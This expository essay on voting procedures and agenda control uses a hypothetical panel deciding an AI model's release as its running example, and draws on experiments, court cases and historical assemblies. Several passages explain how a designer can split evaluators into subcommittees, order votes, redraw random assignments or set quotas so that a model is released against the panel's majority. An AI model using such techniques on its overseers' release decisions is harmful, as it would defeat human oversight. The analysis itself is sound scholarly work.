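| Which of ten questions to ask | 1,023 |

Even if the designer could combine any division of the nine evaluators into groups with any order of eight questions, there would be only about 853 million procedures. A computer testing a million procedures a second would try them all in under 15 minutes.

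However, having few evaluators isn't enough to make control easy. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that choosing which options to add is NP-hard with only three voters under the Copeland rule, which elects the option that beats the most others. Baumeister and colleagues prove hardness with only two evaluators, and de Haan with three. The difficulty comes from long lists of options or complicated logical links between questions. A panel of nine might therefore be hard to control if it judges hundreds of linked questions, but it isn't hard to control if it judges four test plans or three claims about a model.

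### What the designer doesn't know

Studies of control usually assume a well-informed designer. In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012), for example, the chair has "full knowledge of the voters' preferences". Without that knowledge, even a designer who can try every procedure may not know which one to choose.

Suppose nine evaluators sit in three panels of three, and the designer wants a release. The designer knows that exactly four evaluators approve, which is enough if they are suitably divided among the panels, but can't identify all four.

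| Approving evaluators the designer can name | Chance of release with the best seating |
|---|---|
| None or one | 21% |
| Two | 29% |
| Three | 33% |
| Four | 100% |

A designer who can identify only three of the four approving evaluators does best to put two on one panel and the third on another. The model is then released only if the fourth is on the same panel as the third, which has two of the six remaining seats. Almost all the designer's power here depends on identifying the fourth.

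The calculation can also be harder when some rankings have gaps. Bredereck and colleagues show that deciding whether an option could still win is then NP-complete under both parliamentary procedures, even when the order is fixed. A cautious designer would rather know whether an option wins however the gaps are filled. This is easy to determine under the successive procedure but coNP-complete under the amendment procedure.

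With few options, though, the calculation is still manageable. If the designer knows nothing about how nine evaluators rank four options, about 2.6 trillion profiles are possible. Only the number of evaluators with each ranking matters, so there are about 28 million cases to check. A computer can check every order in every case, but the designer can't learn from this which case is real.

Uncertainty gives less protection against choices that favour the same side in every profile, such as a vote on the reasons when the designer wants a release. Similarly, when sincere evaluators use the amendment procedure, the designer never does worse by putting the favoured option last. An option that wins from an earlier place beats the winner of the votes before it and every option after it. If it were moved to last place, it would face one of these options and still win. In the example with four test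 plans, d wins in 8 percent of all orders but in 33 percent of those that put it last.

The designer may also be able to predict the judgements. Bredereck and colleagues note that parliaments have excellent voting records, which allow good predictions of how members will vote. The designer of a standing panel with published votes could predict its judgements in the same way, but this would be much harder for a new panel judging a new kind of case.

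### When the designer sees the judgements first

A designer who sees the judgements before fixing the procedure does not have to predict anything. Suppose each of nine evaluators is equally likely to approve or reject a model, independently of the others, and the designer wants it released. If the designer has to divide the evaluators into three panels without seeing their judgements, and every panel has an odd number of members, the chance of release is 50 percent whatever the panel sizes. If the designer sees the judgements first, the chance rises to 75 percent with equal panels, because four approvals are enough, and to 98 percent with panels of any size, because two are enough.

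A designer who sees the judgements first can also weaken the evaluators' defences. Strategic evaluators can keep plan d from winning under the amendment procedure because they know the order and can see where each vote leads. If they have to submit their rankings before the designer chooses the order, they can't tell which misreport would help them. If they then rank sincerely, the designer can choose an order that makes d win.

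The release panel keeps more of its protection because evaluators who care only about blocking release can deny both p and q in advance. Doing so never helps the model, whether the panel votes on the reasons or the verdict.

Requiring the designer to fix the procedure before seeing the judgements would remove these advantages, but the designer could still benefit from choices that always favour one side. Assigning evaluators to panels at random also helps, but only if the designer can't repeat the draw. With four approvals among nine evaluators, a random draw leads to release 21 percent of the time, so a designer who can see the judgements and keep redrawing would need fewer than five draws on average to get a release.

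## Voting on the procedure itself

Letting the evaluators choose the procedure keeps anyone else from using it to control the outcome, but evaluators who care about the verdict will vote for whichever procedure produces the verdict they want. In the release example, evaluator 1 wants the model released and so favours a vote on the reasons, while evaluators 2 and 3 want it withheld and so favour a vote on the verdict. If they choose the procedure by majority, evaluators 2 and 3 win two to one and then withhold the model by the same majority, so the vote on the procedure is in effect a vote on the verdict.

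The designer also keeps some power, because a vote on procedures needs its own procedure. If the designer makes the premise-based procedure the default and requires all three votes to replace it, evaluator 1 can block the change and get the model released.

### How disagreement moves from verdicts to rules

The political scientist William Riker thought this problem affected institutions in general. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, Riker (1980) noted that a generation of theorists had found that a stable balance of preferences rarely exists. If preferences alone don't settle what a group does, its institutions must matter, and he urged political scientists to study them. But he called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". People support a rule partly for the results they expect from it, so those who expect to lose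 under it have a reason to change it. Rules may outlast any one majority, but the disagreement that makes verdicts unstable can eventually make the rules unstable too.

The four test plans illustrate this. When evaluators vote sincerely under the amendment procedure, each plan wins under at least one order.

| Order of the plans | Winner |
|---|---|
| d, c, b, a | a |
| a, d, c, b | b |
| b, a, d, c | c |
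| c, b, a, d | d |

Suppose the panel votes on these four orders instead of letting the designer choose one. Evaluators who can foresee which plan each order selects will rank the orders as they rank the plans, so the majority cycle among the plans recurs among the orders. If the designer decides when each order comes up for a vote, and the evaluators again vote sincerely, the designer can still get plan d by saving the order that leads to d for the final vote.

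The panel could vote on that sequence too, but then someone would have to decide how to hold that vote, and so on without end. Barberà and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, trace this regress to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who asked in 1962, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Buchanan and Tullock largely avoided the question by concentrating on unanimous consent.

### Rules that select themselves

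A group could stop the regress by finding a rule that chooses itself when used to choose among rules. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that under demanding conditions only a dictatorship does this.

His theorem concerns rules that take everyone's complete ranking of any finite number of options and return one winner. The rule must be neutral, which means it treats all options alike, and unanimous, which means it chooses any option that everyone ranks first. The voters know one another's rankings and care only about the final result, so they rank rules by the options those rules would choose and are indifferent between rules that would choose the same option. A rule is universally self-selective if, for every combination of voters' rankings and against every finite set of rival rules, it selects itself under at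 least one way of breaking these ties. With three or more options, the only neutral and unanimous rules that are universally self-selective are dictatorships.

Majority cycles show why ordinary rules fail. Whichever test plan a rule chooses, a majority prefers another plan, and so prefers a rival rule that would choose that other plan. A rule that decides between two options by majority therefore rejects itself when the only options are itself and that rival.

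The general argument uses the same kind of comparison. Suppose a rule chooses plan a from all four plans, and its only rival would choose b. The voters rank the two rules as they rank a and b, so the rule can select itself only if it would also choose a from a and b alone. The same applies to any larger set of plans that includes a. For a rule that always selects itself, removing losing options can therefore never change the winner, and from this requirement an argument like Arrow's leads to a dictator.

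*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) gives an example in which the Borda count chooses a dictatorship over itself. Two voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count chooses b, but a dictatorship of the first voter would choose a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so the dictatorship wins when all three use the Borda count to choose between the two rules.

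Koray and Slinko object that a universally self-selective rule has to beat some rules that no society would consider. They therefore allow only rules that never choose an option if there is another that everyone prefers. With at least three voters, this adds just one kind of self-selective rule, and few panels would want it either. It sets aside every option that everyone likes less than some other option, then picks from the rest the one that a designated voter likes least.

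Self-selection can also fail to settle anything because too many rules pass. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, 19 voters rank four candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

The Borda count elects a, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner elects b, a runoff between the two candidates with the most first-place votes elects c, and plurality voting elects d. Each voter ranks these four rules in the same order as the candidates they elect. Each rule therefore selects itself when used to choose among the four, and would do so again at every higher level.

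### When the regress ends

The regress can also end when, at some level, every available rule leads to the same result. Suppose seven evaluators rank three plans. Five rank them a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. Plurality voting and the Borda count both choose a. Anti-plurality voting, in which the plan with the fewest last places wins, chooses b.

If the evaluators then vote on the three rules, five of them put anti-plurality last because they prefer a to b. All three rules choose plurality or Borda, however the evaluators break the tie between those two. Both lead to plan a, so another vote would be pointless.

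Suzuki and Horita (2017), in *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules*, study which sets of rules make this possible. With plurality, Borda and anti-plurality on the menu and a very large electorate, the regress fails to converge only when the three rules choose three different options, which happens in a small share of cases. This deadlock can't happen with a menu of Borda, the Hare system and Black's rule, because these rules never pick three different winners from three options. The Hare system repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Suzuki and Horita prove that this menu and several others always converge, apart from ties that become negligible as the electorate grows.

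These results help less with small panels, where ties are common. Convergence also means only that voters who are indifferent between some rules can rank them in a way that ends the regress, but they may not. Somebody also has to decide which rules the panel can vote on. In the example with seven evaluators, a designer who admits only rules that choose b can get b, even though five of the seven prefer a.

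### Counting the results of disputed procedures

A group may be able to decide without agreeing on a procedure. Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes that each member name the procedure they judge right, whether or not it serves their interests. The group applies each member's procedure to the profile, counts the result as one vote, and adopts the option with the most votes.

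In a case based on Dietrich's example, 30 people are electing one of four candidates. Fourteen think plurality voting is the right procedure, eight the Borda count and eight the Hare system. Plurality voting elects candidate 1, and the other two procedures elect candidate 2. If the group first chose a procedure by plurality, it would adopt plurality voting and elect candidate 1. Dietrich's rule elects candidate 2, because 16 of the 30 members favour a procedure that elects candidate 2.

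When more than half the members favour the same procedure, Dietrich's rule gives the same result as that procedure. He also proves that if members may name any procedure, only this rule counts everyone's choice equally, responds to additional support and is neutral between ways of combining the judgements. He limits this defence to cases where the group has no prior information about how similar the options are.

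The proposal has weaknesses that a designer could exploit. Members must first agree which procedures are allowed, so whoever draws up that list can leave some out. The rule also considers only the results of procedures, although people may care how a group reaches its decision. Dietrich acknowledges, for example, that democrats might object even to a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted.

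The most serious problem is that members can lie about which procedure they think is right. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 on the release panel believe in voting on the reasons, while evaluator 3 believes in voting on the verdict. If all three are honest, Dietrich's rule releases the model by two to one. But evaluator 2 opposes the release and can block it by claiming to believe in voting on the verdict. Dietrich suggests collecting everyone's views on procedure once, before any case arises, when members have little reason to lie.

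### Choosing a rule before the case arises

The political scientist Douglas Rae developed a similar idea in 1969 to justify majority rule. Suppose three evaluators have to choose a quota for future releases. Each expects to favour 30 percent of models, independently of the other two, but doesn't know which ones.

| Votes needed to release | Chance that an evaluator gets their way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
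| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 73% |

All three should choose a simple majority, even though each expects to oppose most releases. Barberà and Jackson explain that majority rule satisfies the larger group in every case, and an evaluator who is just like the others is more likely to be in the larger group.

The same reasoning favours voting on the verdict over voting on the reasons. With three evaluators and two reasons, the two procedures give different results only when one evaluator wants the model released and the other two don't. In these cases, an evaluator who is equally likely to be any of the three will therefore get their way twice as often if the panel votes on the verdict.

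This argument assumes that evaluators want to get their way, and that an unwanted release is as bad for them as an unwanted refusal. If an unwanted release is more than twice as bad, all three evaluators in the table should choose unanimity instead. Evaluators who care mainly about being right should compare error rates, as Sah and Stiglitz do, and may reach a different conclusion even under the same uncertainty.

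### Quotas that survive a vote

Barberà and Jackson study evaluators who know their general leanings but not how they will judge the next case. They call a quota self-stable if the group would not vote under that quota to replace it, meaning that for every alternative quota, the number of voters who prefer the alternative is smaller than the current quota.

In their main example, applied here to model releases, ten evaluators judge independently. Six are permissive, each with a 99 percent chance of favouring release, and four are cautious, each with a 1 percent chance. The permissive evaluators prefer a quota of four. If exactly three people favour release, they are almost certainly all permissive, so each permissive evaluator has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. With four in favour, the chance rises to about two in three. By similar reasoning, the cautious evaluators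 prefer a quota of eight.

| Current quota | Most votes for a change | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, from the cautious evaluators | no |
| 5 | 6, from the permissive evaluators | no |
| 6 | 6, from the permissive evaluators | no |
| 7 | 6, from the permissive evaluators | yes |
| 8 | 6, from the permissive evaluators | yes |

Everyone would raise a quota below four and lower a quota above eight. Simple majority, which is six votes here, isn't stable because the six permissive evaluators have just enough votes to lower it.

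Some groups have no self-stable quota. In another example from Barberà and Jackson, three of five voters each have a 50 percent chance of supporting a change, the fourth has a 37.5 percent chance and the fifth has an 18.75 percent chance. Their ideal quotas are two for the first three voters, three for the fourth and four for the fifth. If the quota is two, the last two voters can raise it to three, and the first three can then lower it back to two.

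Once the evaluators know how they judge a model, a vote on the quota can't change the verdict if the same quota applies to both decisions. Supporters of release either already have enough votes or have too few to lower the quota. The danger arises when changing the quota takes fewer votes than approving the release. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent of voters lowered it to 55 percent.

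### When evaluators can predict which side they will take

Choosing the rule in advance stops a designer from tailoring it to a known profile. But evaluators will agree on a fair rule only if, besides not knowing what the next case will be, they expect to be on the winning side about as often as one another. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority is the only self-stable quota when the number of voters is odd and everyone has the same probability of supporting a change, whatever that probability is.

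Fairly small differences in leaning can end this agreement. Suppose two evaluators on a panel of three each approve 60 percent of models. The third will prefer unanimity to simple majority if their own approval rate is below about 43 percent. The other two can still keep majority rule, but the panel now disagrees about the rule before anyone has seen the next model.

Uncertainty about the next case does even less to stop evaluators from choosing a procedure for its results when the procedure always favours the same side. When voting is sincere, a vote on the reasons always favours release, so an evaluator who wants every model released can safely support that procedure before knowing the case.

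The agreement can also weaken when the same people meet repeatedly, because their votes reveal their leanings. In the panel of ten, a single case would probably show who was cautious and who was permissive. Barberà and Jackson point out that even a rule chosen before the evaluators knew their own leanings would last only if it was self-stable once they did. An evaluator who loses one case may still defend a rule that they expect to help them later, but has less reason to do so after losing many. Members may also turn against a rule within a single meeting once they can see how the vote will go. According to Elster's *Nested Majorities* (2009), some deputies to the French Estates-General of 1614 did this.

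A panel can protect its rule by requiring more votes to change the quota than to release a model. Barberà and Jackson show that a two-thirds requirement isn't always enough. In a panel of five cautious and eleven permissive evaluators, with leanings as strong as those in the panel of ten, a simple majority is nine votes. All eleven permissive evaluators want a quota lower than nine, and their votes are just enough to meet the two-thirds requirement for changing it.

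If any change to the quota requires unanimity, simple majority is always safe, but so is any other quota that the group wouldn't unanimously replace. In the panel of ten, the unanimity rule protects every quota from four to eight, so whoever sets the first quota can choose any of these five and the evaluators won't be able to change it.

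## What laboratory committees show

A large flying club had to decide at a single meeting, by majority vote, how many aircraft to keep and which types. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. Two members, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

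Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, applied a theory of agenda influence to the club's decision and tested it in several series of experiments. They claimed that the way options are grouped for adoption or elimination largely determines what a group chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to model mathematically. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, write that control of the agenda alone appears to be enough "within a range of circumstances", but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

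When members vote between groups of options rather than single options, the designer has to predict how they will behave as well as know what they want. Suppose a member ranks four fleets a, b, c, d, from best to worst, and the first vote is between keeping a and d or keeping b and c. The first pair includes both the member's favourite fleet and the one they like least, so two people with this ranking could reasonably vote in opposite ways.

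A real club is also a poor place to test such a theory. If the meeting adopts the fleet the designers wanted, the members may have preferred it anyway, and nobody has a full list of their rankings to check.

### Committees with known preferences

Experimenters solve this by creating the preferences themselves. They give each participant a list of the rewards he or she will receive for each option the committee might choose. As Kormendi and Plott (1980) set out in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, this method assumes that participants value the reward and have no other reason to care which option wins.

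The participants were MBA students at the University of Chicago, who sat on committees of five that each had to choose a point on a map. Each member had an ideal point and scored more the closer the committee's choice came to it. The scores counted towards course grades, but students competed only with those who had the same ideal point on other committees, so nobody gained by making members of their own committee do badly. The committees held their discussions without an experimenter in the room.

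Kormendi and Plott arranged the ideal points so that member 2's was a Condorcet winner. The seven committees they list under ordinary majority rule chose points about 2 units from it on average, on a map where the ideal points lay up to 146 units apart. This accuracy seems to depend heavily on incentives. Kormendi and Plott compare their result with an earlier experiment by Morris Fiorina and Plott, which used the same preferences and paid in cash. Committees in that experiment missed the predicted point by 4.8 units on average when payments were high and by more than 20 when they were low. A designer who predicts a verdict from members' rankings is therefore assuming that the members care about the result.

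### Two subcommittees and a final vote

Plott and Merlob (2017) report the fullest test of a designer's power in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, where they call the technique "committee karate". Ten members had to choose one of 15 options. Each member had a different ranking, and earned $2.50 if the group chose their first choice and about 16 cents less for each place further down.

The experimenters acted as the designer. They could divide the members into two subcommittees of five, give each subcommittee seven of the options, and choose the default, the rules and, in some sessions, the chairs, but they couldn't alter the options or the rankings, or pay anyone to change a vote. Each subcommittee recommended one option, and all ten members then voted between the two. The default was O, which everyone ranked last.

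Within a subcommittee, O was the first motion on the floor. Members had ten seconds to propose a replacement, and a computer picked one proposal at random. If another member seconded it, a majority vote could make it the new motion. This went on until a majority voted to stop. Members could see the record of motions and votes, but they couldn't talk.

Option A was a Condorcet winner for the ten members. Every member ranked it sixth or seventh, but it beat each of the other options by at least six votes to four. Plott and Merlob expected a single committee to choose it, so they set out to get other options chosen.

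The designer's most striking success was getting option K adopted, even though each of eight other options would have beaten it in a majority vote of all ten members.

| | Members | Options | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee 1 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 10 | A, B, D, G, I, K, L | K, which members 5, 6 and 7 prefer to the rest |
| Subcommittee 2 | 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | C, E, F, H, J, M, N | N, which members 2, 3 and 4 prefer to the rest |
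| Final vote | All ten | K, N | K, by six to four |

Six of the ten members prefer A to K, but four of them (2, 3, 8 and 9) sit on the second subcommittee. That leaves only members 1 and 10 to vote for A against K, so A loses three to two. In the final vote, members 8, 9 and 10 prefer K to N, even though they rank K tenth or lower. Both groups of participants faced this arrangement three times and chose K every time.

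Across five such arrangements, the designer's target won 27 of 30 final votes. Option A won only one.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The 30 votes came from just two groups of ten Caltech students, who faced each arrangement three times with the labels changed. Plott and Merlob never had all ten members deliberate as one committee, so their expectation that A would have won rests on earlier experiments. They also left out some targets, partly because they found no division of members and options that would produce them. The designer also needed to know everyone's preferences to build these arrangements.

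Participants voted for the option they preferred in 94.5 percent of the votes on motions, but they had little chance to vote strategically. They knew only their own payoffs and couldn't talk, and the rankings rotated among them each period. Plott and Merlob regard this isolation as a condition of the designer's success, and warn that informal coalitions across subcommittees could undo it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about members who know one another's views and can predict how a vote will go.

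### How much of their power chairs use

In a second set of sessions, only the chair of a subcommittee could second a proposed change, except that someone else had to second the chair's own proposals. This arrangement requires the designer to know much less. The designer appoints a chair whose favourite among the subcommittee's options is the target, and needs to know little more than that the target can win the final vote. But the target won only 10 of 30 final votes, and option A won nine.

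A chair's veto protects an option once the subcommittee has adopted it, but doesn't get it adopted. For example, when member 8 chaired the second subcommittee, the target was E, but three of the five members preferred A. If E was on the floor, the chair could refuse to second A, and if A was on the floor, the majority could vote down E, so whichever came first was safe. In six attempts, the subcommittee chose A four times and E once.

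Game theorists call these safe options the core. Here, an option is in the core if there is no other option that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. The more options the core contained, the less often the subcommittees chose the target.

| Options in the core | Subcommittee decisions | Target chosen | Any core option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 13 (72%) | 13 (72%) |
| Two | 24 | 14 (58%) | 21 (88%) |
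| Three | 18 | 5 (28%) | 18 (100%) |

In two more cases, the second subcommittee chose its target, G, but G lost the final vote to J after the ten members' rankings split evenly between them.

The chairs could have done better. While O was on the floor, member 8 could have kept proposing E and refused to second anything else. Since everyone ranked O last, sincere members would have adopted E, and the chair could then have blocked every alternative. Plott and Merlob acknowledge that a chair may not understand how to use the power. The result of 10 out of 30 therefore reflects inexperienced chairs, and a practised chair might get the target far more often.

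Kormendi and Plott saw similar restraint in committees that could talk. In some, only one member, the convener, could propose amendments. When the convener was member 4, whose ideal point was 131 units from the Condorcet winner, eight committees moved on average a little over a third of the way from the Condorcet winner towards that ideal point. One didn't move at all, and another moved more than 80 units. When the convener was member 3, whose ideal point was 47 units away, five committees ended about 10 units from the Condorcet winner, and not all of them moved in the convener's direction.

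Here too the default was so bad that every member would have preferred the convener's ideal point. A convener who refused to offer anything else could have forced the others to choose between the two. But the others could threaten to vote the proposal down, and such a threat may be credible in a face-to-face meeting. Theory predicted only that the result would lie between the Condorcet winner and the convener's ideal point.

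### What participants thought was fair

Plott and Merlob report that participants considered the mechanism fair, but their questionnaire gives weaker support.

| | Anyone could second | Only the chair could second |
|---|---|---|
| Target won | 90% | 33% |
| Option A won | 3% | 30% |
| Participants who thought the results reflected preferences accurately | 80% | 25% |
| Participants who thought the procedure fair | 55% | 15% |

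Participants objected more to the procedure that manipulated them less successfully. A chair's special power is easy to see, whereas assigning people to subcommittees looks like ordinary administration. Participants didn't know that the designer had a target, so the 55 percent approved of a procedure without knowing its purpose. They also answered after both sets of sessions, so the unpopular chairs may have made the first procedure look better by comparison.

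Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, observe that groups with many options often narrow them down through committee reports, the chair or common consent before the formal choice. Members may accept this as a way to save time, even when it has already settled the result. Anyone who relies on complaints to detect agenda control may therefore miss it.

### When members can return favours

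The order of votes can matter even when a committee decides on unrelated proposals, each of which can pass or fail on its own. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) studied committees of three members voting on three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. All members knew who would gain from each proposal.

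If members care only about their own points, every proposal fails, whatever the order of voting. The third fails because two members would lose points by it and no later vote remains in which the favour could be returned. Voting for the second proposal therefore can't earn anyone support for the third, so the second fails too, and the first fails for the same reason. Yet each member would gain two points if all three proposals passed. Members who trust one another to return favours can get some of this gain, and those whose proposals come early can receive support before they have to return it.

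In the experiment, 225 participants at the University of Konstanz played 12 rounds with changing partners. A chair chose the order in some sessions, and a computer chose it at random in others. Some sessions used secret ballots, and others revealed each member's vote. The table gives the share of members who voted for a proposal that would lose them points.

| | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal | Average number passed |
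|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, secret votes | 35% | 22% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Chair's order, secret votes | 45% | 32% | 20% | 1.53 |
| Random order, open votes | 67% | 40% | 15% | 1.75 |
| Chair's order, open votes | 75% | 51% | 28% | 2.16 |

Early proposals did better in every condition. Chairs noticed this and put their own proposal first 61 percent of the time, second 31 percent and third 8 percent. They put it first more often as the rounds went on.

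The other members reacted according to how the order affected them. When votes were secret, members whose proposal came last supported the first proposal 48 percent of the time if it was another ordinary member's, but only 19 percent if it was the chair's. Those whose proposal came second were more willing to support the chair. Overall, chairs who went first got about as much support as members whom the computer had put first, so resentment didn't cancel the advantage of the position.

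Members punished the chair less when voting was open. Under open voting, members whose proposal came last supported the first proposal 60 percent of the time when it was the chair's and 76 percent when it was another member's. A chair who can see who voted against her can refuse to help them later. Publishing votes may therefore make members more accountable to outsiders but also make it easier for a chair to benefit from the order of proposals.

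Chairs were also more generous than ordinary members. When votes were secret, chairs whose own proposal had passed first voted for the third proposal 48 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for ordinary members in the same position. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that people who choose the order may feel more responsible for its effects. They also point out that a computer chose the chair and that some order was unavoidable, so members may have had little reason to resent the chair's power. A chair who overturned an established order, or got the job by dubious means, might meet more resistance.

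These exchanges depend on members knowing what the others want. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, studied committees whose members had private preferences. Each member had one ordinary vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to use on any of them. A chair who chose the order of proposals might hope that the others would use up their bonus votes before she brought up her own favourite.

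In Casella's theory, the order instead signals where the chair will use her bonus vote. If the others understand the signal, they save their bonus votes for proposals where the chair won't compete, and the chair gains a little. In the laboratory, participants had trouble working this out. Most used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most, and payoffs were effectively the same as if nobody had controlled the order. Controlling the order may therefore do little for a designer if neither they nor the other members know how to use it.

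### From preferences to facts

In all these experiments, members wanted different things and none of them was mistaken. Casella distinguishes such committees from those whose members have different information. A panel that judges whether a model is safe to release belongs mainly to the second kind, and only some of the laboratory results apply to it.

The results that depend on counting votes carry over best to evaluators' judgements. When members vote sincerely, the count is the same whether their rankings express wishes or beliefs. If ten experts ranked 15 explanations of an accident the way Plott and Merlob's participants ranked their options, a designer who knew the rankings could get explanation K adopted by using the same division into subcommittees.

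It is less clear that experts would keep voting the same way. An expert whose six colleagues prefer another option has reason to reconsider, because they may have seen evidence that the expert missed. Discussion can therefore change the experts' preferences, and a designer who separates the experts also controls which evidence each of them hears. The experiments rule out both effects by fixing payments in advance, so a participant paid for option A has no reason to change their mind when others disagree.

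Reciprocity also means something different when the votes are about facts. Fischbacher and Schudy's participants made the group richer by trading votes, since each proposal that passed added two points to the total. But two experts who support each other's findings as a favour put false judgements on the record. Experts who care about accuracy might refuse to do this or punish a chair who encouraged it. Experiments that pay participants only for results can't test whether they would.

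These experiments also cannot show how much a designer harms accuracy, because the choices they posed had no correct answer. To measure that, an experimenter could give participants different pieces of evidence about a question with a known answer, pay them for getting it right, and count how often a change of procedure turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

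## What courts, assemblies and expert committees show

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign committee members their preferences, and often have only the votes. A vote under one procedure doesn't reveal how that person would have voted under another. To show that a procedure changed a verdict, researchers need to know what each member thought about every question and how they voted on the result. Courts come closest to providing this information because judges publish their reasons.

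### A conviction that most justices would have restored

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Oreste Fulminante, whom an Arizona jury had convicted of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter and the trial judge had sentenced to death. While in prison for another crime, Fulminante had confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. The Arizona Supreme Court eventually ordered a new trial without the confession, and the state appealed.

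The justices had to answer up to three questions. Was the confession coerced? If so, could a court apply harmless-error review, which lets a conviction stand if the error did not affect the jury's verdict? If it could, was this error harmless? Fulminante would get a new trial if the confession was coerced and the error was either harmful or not open to harmless-error review.

| Justices | Coerced? | Does harmless-error review apply? | Harmless? | Result that follows from their own views |
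|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | restore the conviction |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | restore the conviction |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | restore the conviction |
| Souter | no | yes | no stated view | restore the conviction |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | restore the conviction, 5–4 |

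Voting on the issues leads to a new trial, while voting on the outcome would have restored the conviction. Fulminante got a new trial because Justice Kennedy, who thought the confession was voluntary, accepted the finding of the five justices who disagreed with him. Since Kennedy also thought the error was harmful, he then had to vote for a new trial. He said he did this in the interests of "providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a capital case.

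We know the procedure changed the verdict here because Kennedy recorded both his own judgement and his reason for voting against it. If he had voted on his own view of the whole case, the state would have won five to four.

The result of voting on the issues also depends on who answers each question. The four justices who thought a coerced confession always requires a new trial still voted on whether this one was harmless, because a majority had decided that the question mattered. Among the five who accepted harmless-error review, three thought the error harmless, Kennedy thought it harmful and Souter gave no view. If only those five had voted on harmlessness, a vote on the issues would have restored the conviction too.

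A similar restriction on the second question would have produced a different precedent. Four of the five justices who extended harmless-error review to coerced confessions thought this confession was not coerced, and so saw no error to review. Of the five who found coercion, four opposed the extension. If only those five had decided how to treat the error, Fulminante would still have received a new trial, but later defendants would have kept an automatic right to one.

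Scholars disagree about which method courts should use. Pettit's argument for putting reasons first supports what Kennedy did. Without his vote, the Court would have restored a conviction even though majorities had found the confession coerced and its use harmful, and lower courts would have struggled to follow both the findings and the result. The argument for voting on outcomes is that a court shouldn't order a result most of its judges think is wrong, particularly when someone's life depends on it. Kornhauser and Sager proposed in *The One and the Many* that judges facing such a conflict should discuss the method openly and vote on it.

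Under that proposal, the whole Court would at least have chosen the method, whereas in this case Kennedy chose it alone. But the justices could have seen which result each method would produce. If the other eight had each voted for the method that gave the result they wanted, they would have split four to four, and Kennedy would still have decided the case.

### Counting by state or by province

In assemblies that vote by group, historians often know how each group voted but not how its members divided. Elster gives an example of how much those divisions can matter. Three groups of 600, 300 and 300 members each decide by majority how to cast the group's single vote. A proposal can pass with 151 supporters in each of the smaller groups and none in the largest, so 302 members can defeat 898.

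The groups have the same relative sizes as the three orders in the French Estates-General of 1789, where the king gave the third estate twice as many deputies as the clergy or the nobility. The Estates never held such a vote, because they turned themselves into a National Assembly whose members voted individually. Voting by order might not have protected the nobles anyway, because parish priests held most of the clergy's seats and many of them sided with the third estate. Some nobles apparently foresaw this alliance and claimed that each order had a veto. Under that rule, 151 nobles could have blocked the other 1,049 deputies.

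Ties within state delegations made it harder for the Continental Congress to pass important measures. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state had one vote, decided by a majority of its delegates, and important measures needed the support of nine of the 13 states. Many states sent only two delegates, the minimum, to save money. If the two disagreed, their state couldn't support the measure. In 1784 Congress calculated how few delegates could block a measure this way.

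| Delegations present | Fewest delegates who can block a nine-state measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 13 states with two delegates each | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| 11 states, nine of them with two delegates | 3 of 25 | 12% |
| 13 states with three delegates each | 10 of 39 | 26% |

Congress asked every state to send at least three delegates. Suppose a measure needs the votes of nine states, and eight two-member delegations support it while the other five are split. Each state then adds a third delegate. If the new delegates in the five split delegations vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the measure fails only if all five oppose it, which happens about 3 percent of the time. This calculation shows what split delegations could block, not how often they did so.

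The rule of one vote per state had begun as a stopgap. When Congress first met in 1774, some delegates wanted to give larger colonies more votes, but they had no reliable population figures and couldn't agree on whether to count wealth. They settled for equal votes and agreed that this shouldn't set a precedent. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 nevertheless used the same rule, and a delegate from New Jersey cited it in the debate on the Senate, asking, "If a proportional representation be right, why do we not vote so here?"

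Elster traces the states' equal representation in the Senate back to that first decision to give them equal votes in the Convention. This is plausible, since equal votes gave small states more bargaining power. But Delaware's delegates also had instructions to leave if the new constitution took away their state's equal vote, so it is hard to tell how much the small states gained from the voting rule and how much from the threat to walk out.

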